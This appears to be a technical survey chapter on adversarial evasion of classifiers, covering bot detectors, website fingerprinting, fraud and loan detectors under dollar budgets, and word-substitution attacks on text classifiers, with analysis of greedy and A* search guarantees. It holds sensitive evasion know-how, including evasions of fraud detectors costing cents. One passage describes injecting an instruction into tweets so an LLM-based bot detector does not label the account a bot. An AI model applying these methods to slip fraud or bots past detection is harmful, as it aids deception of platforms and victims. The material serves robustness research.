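Greedy search suits this setting because every edit has the same cost and, in a linear model, the effects of edits to different features add up. If all the useful edits are available from the start, making the ones with the largest effects first is optimal. Greedy search can be suboptimal when a feature has to pass through an unhelpful bucket to reach a very helpful one, because it evaluates only the next edit. It can also be suboptimal when edits have different costs, as in the toy film review.

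### Evasion priced in dollars

When Kulynych and colleagues limited the operator to edits that online services sold, a ghostwritten tweet or reply cost about $2, and a like or retweet about $0.025. The operator could increase the number of tweets, the number of replies, and the average likes and retweets per tweet, but could not lower these four features or change any others.

| Goal | Accounts with an evasion | Lowest cost | Average cost | Highest cost |
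|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human label | 70% | $0.02 | $35.70 | $281.60 |
| At least 75% confidence in human | 19% | $3.80 | $57.60 | $218.20 |

These shares are about 29 and 8 of the 41 accounts. The highest cost is lower in the second row only because that row excludes the accounts that are hardest to disguise. Even for the basic goal, an evasion was unlikely to exist if the detector was initially more than about 80% confident that the account was a bot.

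Four features with 20 buckets each give at most 160,000 possible accounts, few enough for uniform-cost search to check them all. For the remaining accounts, such a search proves that no evasion exists using these edits. But the priced graph doesn't allow a change of apps, an obvious kind of edit that appears in all ten of the unrestricted evasions printed in the paper.

The dollar amounts are lower bounds because the researchers priced each edit by the smallest increase that reaches the next bucket. Likes and retweets are also averages per tweet, so raising the average by one like on an account with 20 tweets takes 20 likes. The paper's description of the prices doesn't mention this, so the actual cost may be higher still. A defender can safely use the amounts as a minimum cost of evasion, but an operator planning a budget would need the actual price.

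This experiment used uniform-cost search because nobody had derived a heuristic for the dollar prices. Kulynych and colleagues suggest that a weighted norm could provide one and leave the details for later work.

### Classifiers that are not linear

A non-linear classifier has no single set of weights, so the formula for h does not apply directly. One substitute treats the classifier as linear near the current input and uses its gradient:

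h(x) ≈ |f(x)| / ‖∇f(x)‖*

This estimate can be too high. Suppose f(a) = a³ − 7 and the attacker starts at a = 1. The score is −6 and the gradient is 3, so the estimate is two edits. But a single edit reaches a = 2, where the score is 1. Overestimating can make A* delay exploring the cheapest path and return a more expensive one, so the optimality guarantee no longer holds.

The estimate worked well in practice against a support vector machine with a curved boundary, which was as accurate as the linear detector. A uniform-cost search confirmed that every evasion A* found had the minimal cost. But calculating the gradients took so long that A* saved time only with weights above 2.

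Another option is to keep the guarantee by using a proven lower bound on the distance to the curved boundary. The proof of admissibility works with any such bound, including those that formal verification tools produce for neural networks. These bounds take much longer to calculate than the linear formula, and A* needs a new one for every node it evaluates.

The gradient method fails completely for tree ensembles, which combine the votes of many decision trees. An ensemble's score is constant within regions and jumps between them, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, had already found optimal evasions of such classifiers without a graph. They wrote the problem as a mixed integer linear program, similar to the one Dalvi and colleagues used against naive Bayes, and solved it with a standard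 solver. They also offer a faster algorithm that doesn't guarantee an optimal evasion.

An attacker who doesn't know the target classifier can attack a linear substitute and hope that the result also works on the target. Kulynych and colleagues tested the evasions of their linear detector on four non-linear models trained on the same accounts. The basic evasions succeeded in 38% and 49% of attempts against two neural networks, and in 73% and 74% against a support vector machine and a tree ensemble. High-confidence evasions succeeded in 84% to 100% of attempts, depending on the model.

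The minimal-cost evasion stops as soon as it crosses one model's decision boundary, so a model with a slightly different boundary can easily catch it. The minimal cost is therefore a good measure of a particular detector's robustness, but minimizing cost is a poor way to evade an unknown detector. Even when an evasion also works on a second model, there may be a lower-cost way to evade that model.

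### Padding web traffic

In their second experiment, Kulynych and colleagues gave up optimality, and the defender ran the search. Someone watching an encrypted connection can try to guess from the pattern of packets which website a person is visiting. The target classifier did this with 97.8% accuracy on a test set where half of the visits were to monitored websites. The person browsing can mislead it by inserting dummy packets, and the search measures each change by the number of packets added.

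The classifier summarises each sequence of packets by interpolation, so the number of added packets doesn't correspond to a norm on its inputs. The researchers therefore couldn't use the heuristic and used greedy search instead, guided by the classifier's score. It succeeded on all 577 recorded visits, adding an average of 12 packets and at most 52 to visits that averaged 1,750. Existing defences added as many as 3,000 packets, and all but one of those tested worked only 70% to 80% of the time.

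The 12 packets are an upper bound on the minimal cost. The paper calls this bound tight, but the experiment doesn't establish that. The researchers had no lower bound to compare it with, and the true minimum could be a single packet for some visits. The comparison with existing defences is also uneven, because greedy search could query the classifier it was trying to fool and insert packets anywhere in a finished recording, while a user who is still loading a page doesn't yet know the rest of the sequence. The researchers did not test whether the padded visits would also fool other classifiers.

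### Later uses of the method

Later researchers have tended to keep the graph but give up the optimal search. *URET* (Eykholt, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes an IBM toolkit that treats evasion as a path through permitted edits, for inputs as different as mortgage applications and internet domain names. The toolkit offers beam search and simulated annealing, a random search that becomes less likely to accept bad steps as it runs. To save time, it can rank edits with a lookup table or a trained model instead of trying each one. None of these options guarantees a minimal-cost evasion.

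Eykholt and colleagues object that heuristics based on norms are unsuitable for categories. The bot experiment coded the list of apps as yes-or-no inputs, which shows that the proof can handle categories, but an admissible estimate can still be too low to save time. Eykholt and colleagues' toolkit improves on the earlier software by letting users supply a function that recalculates dependent features after every edit, which would keep an account's number of apps consistent with its list.

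Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) tested best-first search directly in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*. They credit the method to Kulynych and colleagues and to later work on fraud data. They ran it against five kinds of neural network on each of four datasets: phishing links, loans, botnet traffic and intensive-care patients. It lowered the classifier's accuracy by less than three percentage points in 12 of the 20 combinations. It did better on loans, where accuracy fell by 8 to 29 points. In the slowest case, it took 10,472 seconds, while the researchers' own attack took 25.

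These results concern coverage and provide little evidence about the optimality guarantee. Simonetto and colleagues stopped the search after 100 iterations and accepted any evasion within a fixed distance, not just the optimal one. They also counted an attack as failed if its output broke a known relation between features, for example by making a web address shorter than the host name inside it. They say best-first search doesn't support such relations.

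The researchers' own attack, which combines gradients with an evolutionary search, reduced one phishing detector's accuracy from 93.6% to 8.9%. Best-first search reduced it only to 93.2%, so the detector might have looked robust if tested with that search alone.

Better heuristics could make exact search practical for more classifiers. *Learning Admissible Heuristics via Cost Partitioning* (2026) trains a neural network to produce estimates that are guaranteed never to be too high. Whenever both the learned heuristic and an existing admissible one solved a problem, their solutions had the same cost. But the learned estimates were weak on some of the larger problems, and the method is for automated planning, where a program has an explicit description of what each action does. A neural classifier has no comparable description of how an edit will affect its label.

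Bot detectors have also moved on from linear models. *What Does the Bot Say?* (2024) reports that detectors based on large language models performed best on two standard datasets. It also reports that bots can evade detection more easily than before, especially by older detectors, when they use language models to rewrite their posts and choose their connections. More recent accounts were hard to study because Twitter, now called X, had ended its academic data access programme.

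*Breaking and Defending LLM-Powered Social Media Bot Detection Systems* (2026) describes a detector that gives a language model an account's tweets and profile and asks for a one-word answer, "Human" or "Bot". One attack inserts an instruction not to classify the account as a bot. The 2018 graph has no such edit because its detector doesn't use the text. A one-word answer also gives an outside attacker no score or gradient for estimating the remaining cost.

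## Fraud detection: greedy search under a money budget

A fraudster can profit from any evasion that costs less than it brings in, even if a cheaper one exists. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, therefore search the transformation graph for any evasion within a budget. They use greedy search, which has no optimality guarantee, and also run uniform-cost search to measure how much more the greedy attacks cost than the cheapest ones.

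The inputs are rows of a table, with features such as the amount of a payment and the device that sent it. Kireev and colleagues require only that the edited row could exist and that the attacker can afford it, because the real limit is what each change costs. Attacks on images and text usually have to stay close to the original so that people don't notice the edit or so that the meaning survives, but neither reason applies well to a card payment. It is unclear what "imperceptible" would mean for a switch from an Android phone to an iPhone, and a fraudster who gets $2,000 past the detector instead of $200 has made an obvious change and is better off for it.

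### Budgets and profits

A cost-bounded attacker has a budget ε and looks for any x′ such that

F(x′) ≠ y and c(x, x′) ≤ ε

where F is the target classifier, y is the correct label of x, and c is the cost of turning x into x′. The cost is a sum over the changed features, but each feature can have its own pricing rule. For loan applications, the researchers model a practice in which an applicant pays to share the account of someone with a perfect credit score. Each round closes half the gap to the maximum score of 1, at an assumed $10,000. Going from 0.5 to 0.75 therefore costs the same as going from 0.9 to 0.95. The A* heuristic for the bot detector can't use such a price directly, because the price depends on the starting value and so isn't a norm of the change.

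A utility-bounded attacker also considers the gain g, such as the amount of the payment, and wants a profit of at least τ:

F(x′) ≠ y and g(x′) − c(x, x′) ≥ τ

If the edits leave the gain unchanged, each input has its own budget of g(x) − τ. An attacker who wants to keep at least $50 can spend up to $150 disguising a $200 payment, but won't attempt a $40 one.

When Kireev and colleagues trained loan classifiers against attackers with a fixed budget, the training did little to stop profit-seeking attackers, and at one setting it increased their profit. Training against profit-seeking attackers helped against both kinds. Both methods require the defender to estimate the prices an attacker pays. A detector trained for a $10 budget did badly against an attacker with $1,000.

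A simpler defence is to delete every feature that the attacker can change, so no attack in the stated edit space can succeed. Deleting these features lowered accuracy from 77.5% to 77.3% on Twitter accounts, but from 75.5% to 68.5% on card payments and from 68.0% to 55.6% on loans, where random guessing gets 50.1%.

### Gain per dollar

In this graph, two inputs are neighbours if they differ in one feature. From the current input v, the Universal Greedy algorithm moves to the affordable neighbour t with the highest value of

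(f(t) − f(v)) / c(v, t)

where f is the classifier's confidence in the label that the attacker wants. The attack is black-box, but it needs this confidence and not just the label.

For card payments, Kireev and colleagues price a new device type at $0.10, because software can fake it, and a new email domain at $0.20, because someone has to register an address. A new card type costs $20, roughly the price on darknet markets. Suppose, using invented confidence figures, that a detector is 20% confident that a fraudulent payment is legitimate and will accept it above 50%.

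| Change | Cost | New confidence | Gain per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device type | $0.10 | 0.40 | 2.0 |
| Email domain | $0.20 | 0.55 | 1.75 |
| Card type | $20 | 0.70 | 0.025 |

The rule picks the device type, but the detector still blocks the payment, so the search continues from there. Changing the email domain alone would have gotten the payment through, but the published algorithm tests for success only at the input it moves to.

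The rule comes from methods for maximising submodular functions, which have diminishing returns. Greedy search can have an approximation guarantee for these functions, but Kireev and colleagues don't show that their classifiers are submodular, so the guarantee doesn't transfer.

### Success within the budget

The researchers tested the attack on about 600,000 card payments, more than 3,400 Twitter accounts and 300,000 home-loan applications. An attacker could change three features of a payment and 28 of the 33 features of a loan application. The classifiers were logistic regression, gradient-boosted decision trees, and TabNet, a neural network designed for tabular data.

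They also compared the greedy rule with three others. Basic Greedy uses the confidence itself instead of the gain in confidence. Potential Search favours inputs that look close to evasion and leave much of the budget unspent. The third is a variant of A*. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded, averaged over the three classifiers. In the "break-even" columns, the attacker spends no more than the input is worth.

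| Rule | Payments, $10 | Payments, $30 | Payments, break-even | Accounts, $1,000 | Accounts, $10,000 | Accounts, break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Greedy | 45.3% | 56.6% | 56.2% | 80.2% | 85.4% | 21.6% |
| A* variant | 42.4% | 55.6% | 55.3% | 77.6% | 84.5% | 20.3% |
| Potential Search | 45.3% | 55.1% | 56.2% | 80.0% | 85.2% | 21.5% |
| Basic Greedy | 42.4% | 55.5% | 55.4% | 80.4% | 85.0% | 21.6% |

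A $10 budget can't buy a new card, so every evasion in the first column costs at most 30 cents. This means about 80% of the evasions that greedy search found with a $30 budget were possible for 30 cents or less. For Twitter accounts, the gain is one dollar per follower. Most bots could pass as human for $1,000, but only about a fifth were worth disguising.

Results differed widely between classifiers, which the averages don't show. The attack could get nearly all payments past TabNet, with an average profit of $125 if the whole payment counts as gain. The success rate against logistic regression was at least 50 percentage points lower, but that model was right only 62% of the time.

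Wider beams didn't improve the success rate. With a $10 budget, beams of 1, 10 and 100 candidates all succeeded on 45.3% of payments. With $30, the rates were 56.6%, 56.0% and 56.5%. At $10, the widest beam had about a sixth as many successes per unit of time as the narrowest. This is weak evidence about text, because a payment with three editable features gives a beam far fewer alternative sequences of edits to keep than a 100-word review does.

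With no budget limit, the reported success rate of greedy search on payments jumps to 68.2%, while the wider beams stay at 56.0% and 56.5%. But all three changes together cost only $20.30, so a $30 budget already allows every change that an unlimited one does. The 68.2% is probably an error or comes from a different sample.

Money budgets are still uncommon in this field. *FraudBench* (2026) attacks the same card payments but limits the change to each standardised feature, and leaves monetary budgets to future work. Its attack cut a neural detector's score for ranking frauds above legitimate payments from 0.433 to 0.075, where 1 is perfect. That shows the detector is fragile, but not what the evasion would cost. *πCreds* (2026) uses a cost budget for an attacker who adds transactions to a financial record. The attack starts with copies of the cheapest useful transaction, then makes random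 swaps that stay within the budget and keeps those that increase the model's error. The attack has no optimality guarantee either.

### How much greedy search overspends

To measure the price of giving up optimality, Kireev and colleagues divided the cost of each greedy evasion by the minimal adversarial cost from uniform-cost search. The median ratio was 1, so at least half of the greedy evasions were optimal. The mean was 1.80 over all the classifiers and 1.03 for TabNet. In a few cases, the ratio exceeded 100. (Their printed formula for uniform-cost search has the same slip as the bot-detector paper, so the ratios are correct only if the code used the full path cost.)

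The prices explain this odd distribution. The plot covers card payments, where an evasion can cost only $0.10, $0.20, $0.30, or one of four amounts from $20 to $20.30. The ratio is therefore either at most 3 or at least 66. A ratio above 100 means that the search bought a new card when changing just the device or just the email domain would have been enough. Such payments could raise the mean from 1 to 1.80 even if they made up less than 1% of the total.

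The invented payment shows how this can happen. Suppose the detector treats a new device combined with a new email domain as suspicious, so that making both changes gives a confidence of only 0.35. Once greedy search has changed the device, changing the email domain would lower the confidence. It buys a card instead and evades the detector for $20.10, when the minimum was $0.20.

With a $10 budget, the same search would do better. The card would exceed the budget, so the search would change the email domain despite the loss of confidence. It would then undo the device change, which counts as an ordinary edit in this graph, and reach the 20-cent evasion. An attacker could exploit this by starting with a small budget and raising it only after a failure. Checking every neighbour for success, instead of only the chosen one, would also fix this example.

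A fraudster making $125 per payment can tolerate spending an unnecessary $20. The error is more serious for a bank that uses greedy search to estimate the cost of evading its detector, because the estimate for some payments will be 100 times too high. The comparison also leaves out the loan applications, where greedy search has many more chances to go wrong because there are 28 editable features.

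*Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison on websites described by 30 features. Changes that take hours or days, such as getting a new security certificate, cost 1 or 2 units, and slow ones, such as building up web traffic, cost 4 or 8. With the full set of features and a budget of 2, the share of sites that greedy search disguised was at most 8 percentage points lower than for uniform-cost search, even with only 50 queries. The gap narrowed quickly with more queries.

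Greedy search had few chances to go wrong here too, because the median minimal cost was 2 for all four classifiers and at least 78% of the edits in the minimal-cost evasions were to just three features. But uniform-cost search took a median of only 0.3 seconds per site, so a defender who can run the classifier freely has little reason to accept the greedy answer on a problem of this size.

### Why the A* variant has no guarantee

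The A* variant in the table uses the classifier's confidence in the original label as its heuristic. This is a reasonable guide, since lower confidence often means that an evasion is near, but it isn't admissible. Confidence has no fixed relation to dollars, so it can exceed the true remaining cost. For example, if a detector is 90% confident that a payment is fraudulent and a 10-cent change would flip the label, the heuristic is 0.9 and the true remaining cost is 0.1.

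Even an admissible heuristic wouldn't have guaranteed that this variant finds the cheapest attack, because Kireev and colleagues ran it with a beam of one. The proof that A* is optimal assumes that some input on the cheapest path is still in the queue, and a search that keeps only one candidate may already have discarded that input.

### Feasible by construction

Greedy search does guarantee a valid result, because every node in the graph is a row with permitted values. Methods designed for images lack this guarantee. When *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) applied one without constraints to a table, values in the column for the customer's state went as high as 247,739.

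Each feature in the graph must have a finite list of values, so Kireev and colleagues place continuous features on a grid. Suppose that raising a declared income by $1 costs $1, and an increase of $400 would get a loan approved. If the grid has steps of $1,000, the attacker would have to pay $1,000, and with a budget of $500 the search could miss the evasion. Uniform-cost search is optimal only on the same grid, so the measured ratios don't include losses caused by the grid.

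The guarantee also assumes that the attacker can change each feature independently. The researchers say they avoided features that depend on each other, but their list for loan applications includes three that do. These record whether the applicant's registered region differs from the home region, whether it differs from the work region, and whether the home and work regions differ. If all three regions are the same, changing only one of these answers produces an impossible applicant, but the search can make that change for $100.

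Deleting the impossible rows from the graph wouldn't fully solve this. A person who moves both home and job to a new region changes two of the answers at once. Changing either answer alone gives an impossible row, so after the deletion no path would lead to this possible applicant. The graph would need edges that change linked features together, which the toolkit by Eykholt and colleagues allows.

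### Attacks on linked features

Many attacks on tabular models still ignore links between features. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) reviewed 53 studies and found that only 13 handled all three main kinds of constraint: which features can change, which values each can take, and how features relate to one another.

In *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation*, Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues (2025) write the relations as inequalities gⱼ(x′) ≤ bⱼ and search for a small change that flips the label. They use an augmented Lagrangian, which adds a penalty to the objective for every broken inequality and increases the penalties as the search goes on. The penalties push the output towards satisfying the constraints but don't guarantee that it will, so the researchers check each result and count a success only if every stated constraint holds. This lowers coverage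 when the search ends on an invalid row.

On loan data, their attack succeeded on 45.2% of inputs within 300 steps, compared with 19.4% for an evolutionary search and none for a standard gradient attack that ignores the constraints. The evolutionary search did better, 69.4% to 56.6%, when it and their attack both had 625 steps and it could use a larger population. Their attack also succeeded on 91.2% of readings from a water-treatment plant, but the only relation it had to satisfy there was learned from normal readings, so satisfying that relation doesn't show that the readings are physically possible.

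Simonetto and colleagues combine penalties with a repair step. If one feature must equal a formula of other features, the attack recalculates it after every move. The penalties enforce the other relations. Their gradient attack reduced one loan classifier's accuracy from 68.3% to 0.2%, but had no effect on any of the five classifiers for a botnet traffic dataset with 360 constraints.

Other methods do guarantee that the stated relations hold. *Deep generative models as an adversarial attack strategy for tabular machine learning* (2024) adds a layer that changes each generated row as little as needed to satisfy a set of linear inequalities. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) first finds an evasion, then uses a logic solver to change some of its features so that all the constraints hold. These changes can undo the evasion, so the method tries to change as few features as possible.

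The value of such a guarantee depends on the list of constraints. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, point out that every row satisfying the list is possible in reality only if the list includes all the real constraints. Ben-Tov and colleagues learn their constraints from data. On a bank's marketing records, their chosen set of 5,000 constraints accepted 88.3% of genuine rows and rejected 75.1% of deliberately corrupted ones.

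They also tried the attacks by hand on 11 real phishing websites. They could change up to about 55% of the sites to evade the detector, but enforcing the learned constraints worked no better than keeping the number of changed features small. The learned constraints ensured, for example, that a web address didn't contain more digits than characters, but they missed subtler relations between the proportions of different kinds of link on a page.

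## Fake-news and spam classifiers: when greedy replacement is provably near the best

Kireev and colleagues took their greedy rule from the theory of diminishing returns, but they didn't show that a fraud detector's scores behave that way. In *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, Lei, Wu and colleagues (2019) set out to prove diminishing returns for two simplified neural networks that classify text. Where the proof holds, greedy search achieves at least 63% of the best possible rise in score. However, the networks Lei and colleagues attacked in their experiments don't meet the proof's conditions.

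### Choosing which words to replace

The attacker may replace at most m words of a text, choosing from a list of substitutes for each word, and wants the highest possible score for a target label such as "real news". For a set S of words, let f(S) be the highest score the attacker can reach by changing only words in S. The problem is to find

max f(S) subject to |S| ≤ m

The attacker can always leave a word in S unchanged, so f never falls when S grows.

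The problem is NP-hard. Lei and colleagues show this with the subset-sum problem, which Lowd and Meek also used. Suppose each word carries a number, its only substitute carries zero, and the score is highest when the numbers left in the text add up to exactly 100. An algorithm that always found the best replacements would then reveal whether any of the numbers add up to 100. (The printed proof maximises the distance from the desired total, which must be a slip for minimising it.)

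### Diminishing returns

A function of sets is submodular if an element never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller set inside it:

f(X ∪ {e}) − f(X) ≥ f(Y ∪ {e}) − f(Y) whenever X ⊆ Y and e is not in Y

The guarantee for greedy search is a classic result from 1978, and the proof is short. Measure f as the rise above the original score, and let OPT be the best rise with m words. Suppose greedy search has reached the set S. Adding all the words of the best set to S would bring the rise to at least OPT, so together they add at least OPT − f(S). Because returns diminish, their separate gains add up to at least their joint gain, and so at least one of these m words adds 1/m of the shortfall or more. Greedy search picks a word at least as good as that one. After m steps, the remaining shortfall is

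OPT − f(S) ≤ (1 − 1/m)^m × OPT ≤ OPT/e

Greedy search therefore achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible rise. The guarantee is 75% with two replacements and falls towards 63% as the number of replacements, m, grows.

If the best possible rise is 0.8, for example, greedy search guarantees a rise of only about 0.51. If flipping the label requires a rise of 0.65, the search may fail even though an evasion exists.

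### The convolutional network

A convolutional text classifier reads a text in windows of a few words. Each of its filters computes a number for every window from the words' vectors, and the network keeps only the highest number for each filter. The output is a weighted sum of these maxima. Lei and colleagues' first theorem states that f is submodular under these conditions:

- The windows do not overlap.
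- The weights in the final sum are all non-negative.
- No replacement lowers any filter's reading of a word.
- The activation function, which each filter applies to its sum, never decreases.
- The network has no dropout layer, which switches off random units, and no softmax layer, which turns scores into probabilities.

A replacement helps a filter only if it beats the filter's current maximum. Earlier replacements can only have raised that maximum, so returns diminish.

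In an invented example, a fake-news detector processes the headline "Insiders reveal shocking plan" in one-word windows. It adds up the maximum outputs of its four filters, all of which are 0 for the original headline. Three of the words have one substitute each, and the attacker can replace two of them.

| Replacement | Filter 1 | Filter 2 | Filter 3 | Filter 4 | Rise alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
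| insiders → officials | 0.21 | 0 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.42 |
| reveal → report | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| shocking → surprising | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

Greedy search picks "officials" first. Either of the other words then adds only 0.20, for a total rise of 0.62. The best pair is "report" and "surprising", with a rise of 0.80. The greedy result satisfies the guarantee, but it doesn't flip a label that needs a rise of 0.65.

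The third condition excludes many real substitutes. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Effective and Imperceptible Adversarial Textual Attack via Multi-objectivization*, attacked BERT, a widely used language model, with the text "arguably the year's silliest movie". They were trying to raise a score, but replacing "arguably" with "probably" lowered it from 0.0041 to 0.0020. An attacker can discard a substitute that lowers the total score, but the theorem also requires that no single filter's output falls.

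### Two conditions missing from the theorem

The printed theorem allows windows of several words, but its proof treats a whole window as the unit of replacement. It fails when the attacker replaces single words that work together, as in a negation.

Suppose a classifier processes the review "Nice staff, not bad food" in two-word windows, so that "not bad" fills the second window, and an attack can replace "not" with "hardly" and "bad" with "poor". The classifier wrongly treats "hardly poor" as criticism because one filter adds 2 for "hardly" and 2 for "poor", subtracts 3, and turns any negative result into 0. Changing either word alone leaves the filter at 0, but changing both raises it to 1. So "poor" adds more after "hardly" than it does alone, even though the network meets every printed condition.

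Greedy search can miss such a pair. If replacing "staff" with "crew" raises the score by 0.1 through another filter, a greedy attacker with two replacements takes "crew" first and then finds no single replacement that raises the score further. The search ends at 0.1, while the best pair gives 1. Since the 0.1 could be any small number, greedy search isn't guaranteed to reach any fixed fraction of the best score.

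The theorem also fails when a word has more than one substitute, even with one-word windows. Suppose three filters all start at 0. The first word has two substitutes, which give filter outputs of (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1.5). The second word's only substitute gives (0, 1, 0), and the third's gives (1, 0, 0). Replacing the third word adds 0.5 to f when the first word is also replaced, but adds 1 when the first two are, so returns increase.

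A greedy search that never revises its choices picks the substitute (1, 1, 0) for the first word, which gives a rise of 2. Replacing the other words then adds nothing. The best combination uses the other substitute for the first word and gives a rise of 3.5, so the greedy search reaches 57% of the best rise, below the 63% guarantee. With one-word windows, another standard theorem still guarantees the greedy search at least half of the best rise.

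### The recurrent network

A recurrent network reads a text one word at a time and updates a hidden state, which is its running summary of the text so far. In Lei and colleagues' second theorem, this summary is a single number:

hₜ = φ(w hₜ₋₁ + u·vₜ₋₁ + b)

Here v is the vector of the word just read, u·v turns it into one number, b is a constant, and φ is the activation function. The output is the final h multiplied by a weight y. The theorem requires w and y to be positive and φ to be non-decreasing and concave (its slope never increases).

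Suppose φ is the square root, w and y are 1, b is 0, the hidden state starts at 0, and the text has two words that each count for 0. Replacing the first with a word that counts for 16 raises the output from 0 to 2. If the attacker has already replaced the second with a word that counts for 5, the same change raises the output only from 2.24 to 3. Several substitutes for a word cause no difficulty in this network, because the one with the highest number is always best.

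The common activation functions don't meet the last condition. Sigmoid and tanh, which are S-shaped, get steeper as their input rises towards zero, and ReLU, which turns negative inputs into 0, gets steeper at zero.

A softmax layer causes the same problem in either network. With two labels, it converts a raw score z into the probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). If z starts at −4 and two replacements each add 2, the probability goes from 2% to 12% to 50%, so the second replacement adds almost four times as much as the first. Greedy search still picks the same words, because a higher raw score always means a higher probability, but the 63% guarantee applies only to the raw score. For example, the best replacements might raise z from −6 to 2, which gives a probability of 88%. If greedy search achieved 63% of that rise, the probability would be only 28%.

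### The networks in the experiments

Neither theorem covers the attacks that Lei and colleagues ran. They attacked a convolutional network with three-word windows and 5% dropout, and an LSTM (a recurrent network with a more elaborate memory) with 512 hidden units instead of one. They offered up to 15 substitutes per word. In an April 2019 preprint, they wrote that their submodularity result holds "under simplifying assumption", but they left those words out of the conference abstract.

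The three tasks were to detect fake news, filter spam in a public email collection called Trec07p, and tell one-star from five-star Yelp reviews.

Plain greedy search is slow because it tests every substitute for every word before each replacement. Lei and colleagues use the gradient to shorten the list, which makes the attack white-box:

1. Find the five words whose vectors have the largest gradients, meaning that small changes to them would affect the target label's score most.
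2. Test the combinations of substitutes for those words and keep the best one.
3. Repeat until the target label's probability reaches 70% or the limit on changed words runs out.

Testing combinations lets the attack find a pair such as "hardly poor" if both words are among the five. If each of the five had 15 substitutes, one round would test about a million texts, so the short running times suggest that the real lists were much shorter.

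Lei and colleagues compared this method with two earlier attacks on the convolutional network, using the same substitutes. One is a greedy search by Kuleshov and colleagues that replaces one word at a time. The other, by Gong and colleagues, assumes the score changes linearly along the gradient. Under that assumption the effects of replacements add up, so an algorithm can find the best set of replacements in polynomial time. But the assumption is poor, because even synonyms can have vectors that are far apart.

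The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded, with the running time in brackets. The paper gives no unit for the times.

| Dataset | Limit on changed words | One word at a time | Straight-line gradient | Gradient-guided greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 5% | 26.2% (0.79) | 9.9% (0.13) | 39.7% (0.26) |
| News | 20% | 28.4% (1.46) | 12.8% (0.21) | 45.4% (0.31) |
| Email | 5% | 5.1% (0.19) | 0.9% (0.03) | 12.9% (0.07) |
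| Email | 20% | 24.9% (0.33) | 3.4% (0.05) | 45.3% (0.09) |
| Yelp | 5% | 12.7% (0.15) | 4.2% (0.02) | 20.7% (0.02) |
| Yelp | 20% | 45.0% (0.21) | 9.1% (0.03) | 55.9% (0.05) |

The gradient-guided method did best in every row and took between 13% and 37% as long as the one-word search. Part of its lead comes from dropout, which Lei and colleagues left on during the attacks. Dropout makes the scores fluctuate randomly, which can hide the effect of changing one word more easily than the larger effect of changing five at once. Most classifiers run with dropout off, so the lead might be smaller in practice.

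The approximation guarantee belongs to plain greedy search, the slower and less successful method. Lei and colleagues don't prove one for the gradient-guided version.

### Paraphrasing sentences as well

The full joint attack first paraphrases whole sentences, using a trained model to suggest candidates and greedy search to choose among them. It then replaces individual words with the gradient-guided method. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy, so lower figures mean a stronger attack. The joint attack could change up to 20% of the words, plus up to 20% of the sentences in news and reviews and 60% in emails. The earlier greedy attack could change up to 50% of the words but paraphrased no sentences. The greedy attack's "reported" figures come from Kuleshov and colleagues, and its "rerun" figures come from Lei and colleagues' own implementation, which used the same word substitutes as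 the joint attack.

| Dataset | Classifier | No attack | Joint attack | Earlier attack, reported | Earlier attack, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | Convolutional | 93.1% | 35.4% | 71.0% | 70.5% |
| News | LSTM | 93.3% | 16.5% | 37.0% | 22.8% |
| Email | Convolutional | 99.1% | 48.6% | 64.5% | 63.5% |
| Email | LSTM | 99.7% | 31.1% | 39.8% | 37.6% |
| Yelp | Convolutional | 93.6% | 23.1% | 39.0% | 41.2% |
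| Yelp | LSTM | 96.4% | 30.0% | 24.0% | 29.2% |

The joint attack was stronger in five of the six cases. The exception was the LSTM on Yelp reviews, where the earlier attack was stronger by a clear margin in its reported result and by less than a percentage point in the rerun. But the earlier attack was allowed to change far more words.

Much of the joint attack's strength comes from the larger edit space. On Yelp reviews, changing up to 10% of the words flipped the LSTM's label in only about 5% of cases. When the attack first paraphrased up to 60% of the sentences, the success rate rose to almost 60%. By comparison, the gradient-guided search never beat the one-word search by more than 21 percentage points on the convolutional network.

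Lei and colleagues also retrained the classifiers with adversarial examples made from 20% of the training texts. Accuracy under attack rose in all six cases. For the convolutional network on Yelp, for example, it rose from 23.1% to 44.4%. Accuracy on unedited texts barely changed.

To check the quality of the edited texts, Lei and colleagues asked five people to label 60 texts, half original and half edited, and to rate how likely it was that a human had written each one. By majority vote, the raters correctly labelled 50% of the edited news articles, 80% of the edited emails and all of the edited reviews. The researchers report similar results for the originals.

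This is weak evidence that the edits preserved the meaning. If the 30 edited texts were divided equally among the three datasets, each percentage is based on ten texts. Guessing would also label half of the news articles correctly. Nobody asked the raters whether an edited text meant the same as its original. In one printed example, the edits changed five men who "played a part" in a bombing to five people who "took a shot" in it.

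### How often returns diminish in practice

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack*, tested the assumption that the attack's objective is submodular. They used 100 texts from each of three datasets, with a different neural classifier for each dataset, and found that the objective was submodular for only one of the 300 texts.

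They also give an example from BERT in which one replacement raised the target label's probability by 2.9 millionths when made alone, but by 4.8 millionths when made after another replacement, "cinema". Softmax doesn't fully explain the difference, because at such low probabilities a fixed rise in the raw score would increase the probability by the same percentage each time, and here the increases were 12% and 18%.

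Liu and colleagues therefore propose a local search that can also undo a replacement or swap one substitute for another. They derive a bound that includes a correction for how far the objective is from submodular. For one short film review, the bound guaranteed a score close to 0.5, but calculating the correction required listing every possible text, which already reveals the best one. In six tests, greedy search's success rate was at most 3 percentage points below local search's. Without submodularity, greedy search loses its guarantee, but it doesn't necessarily do badly.

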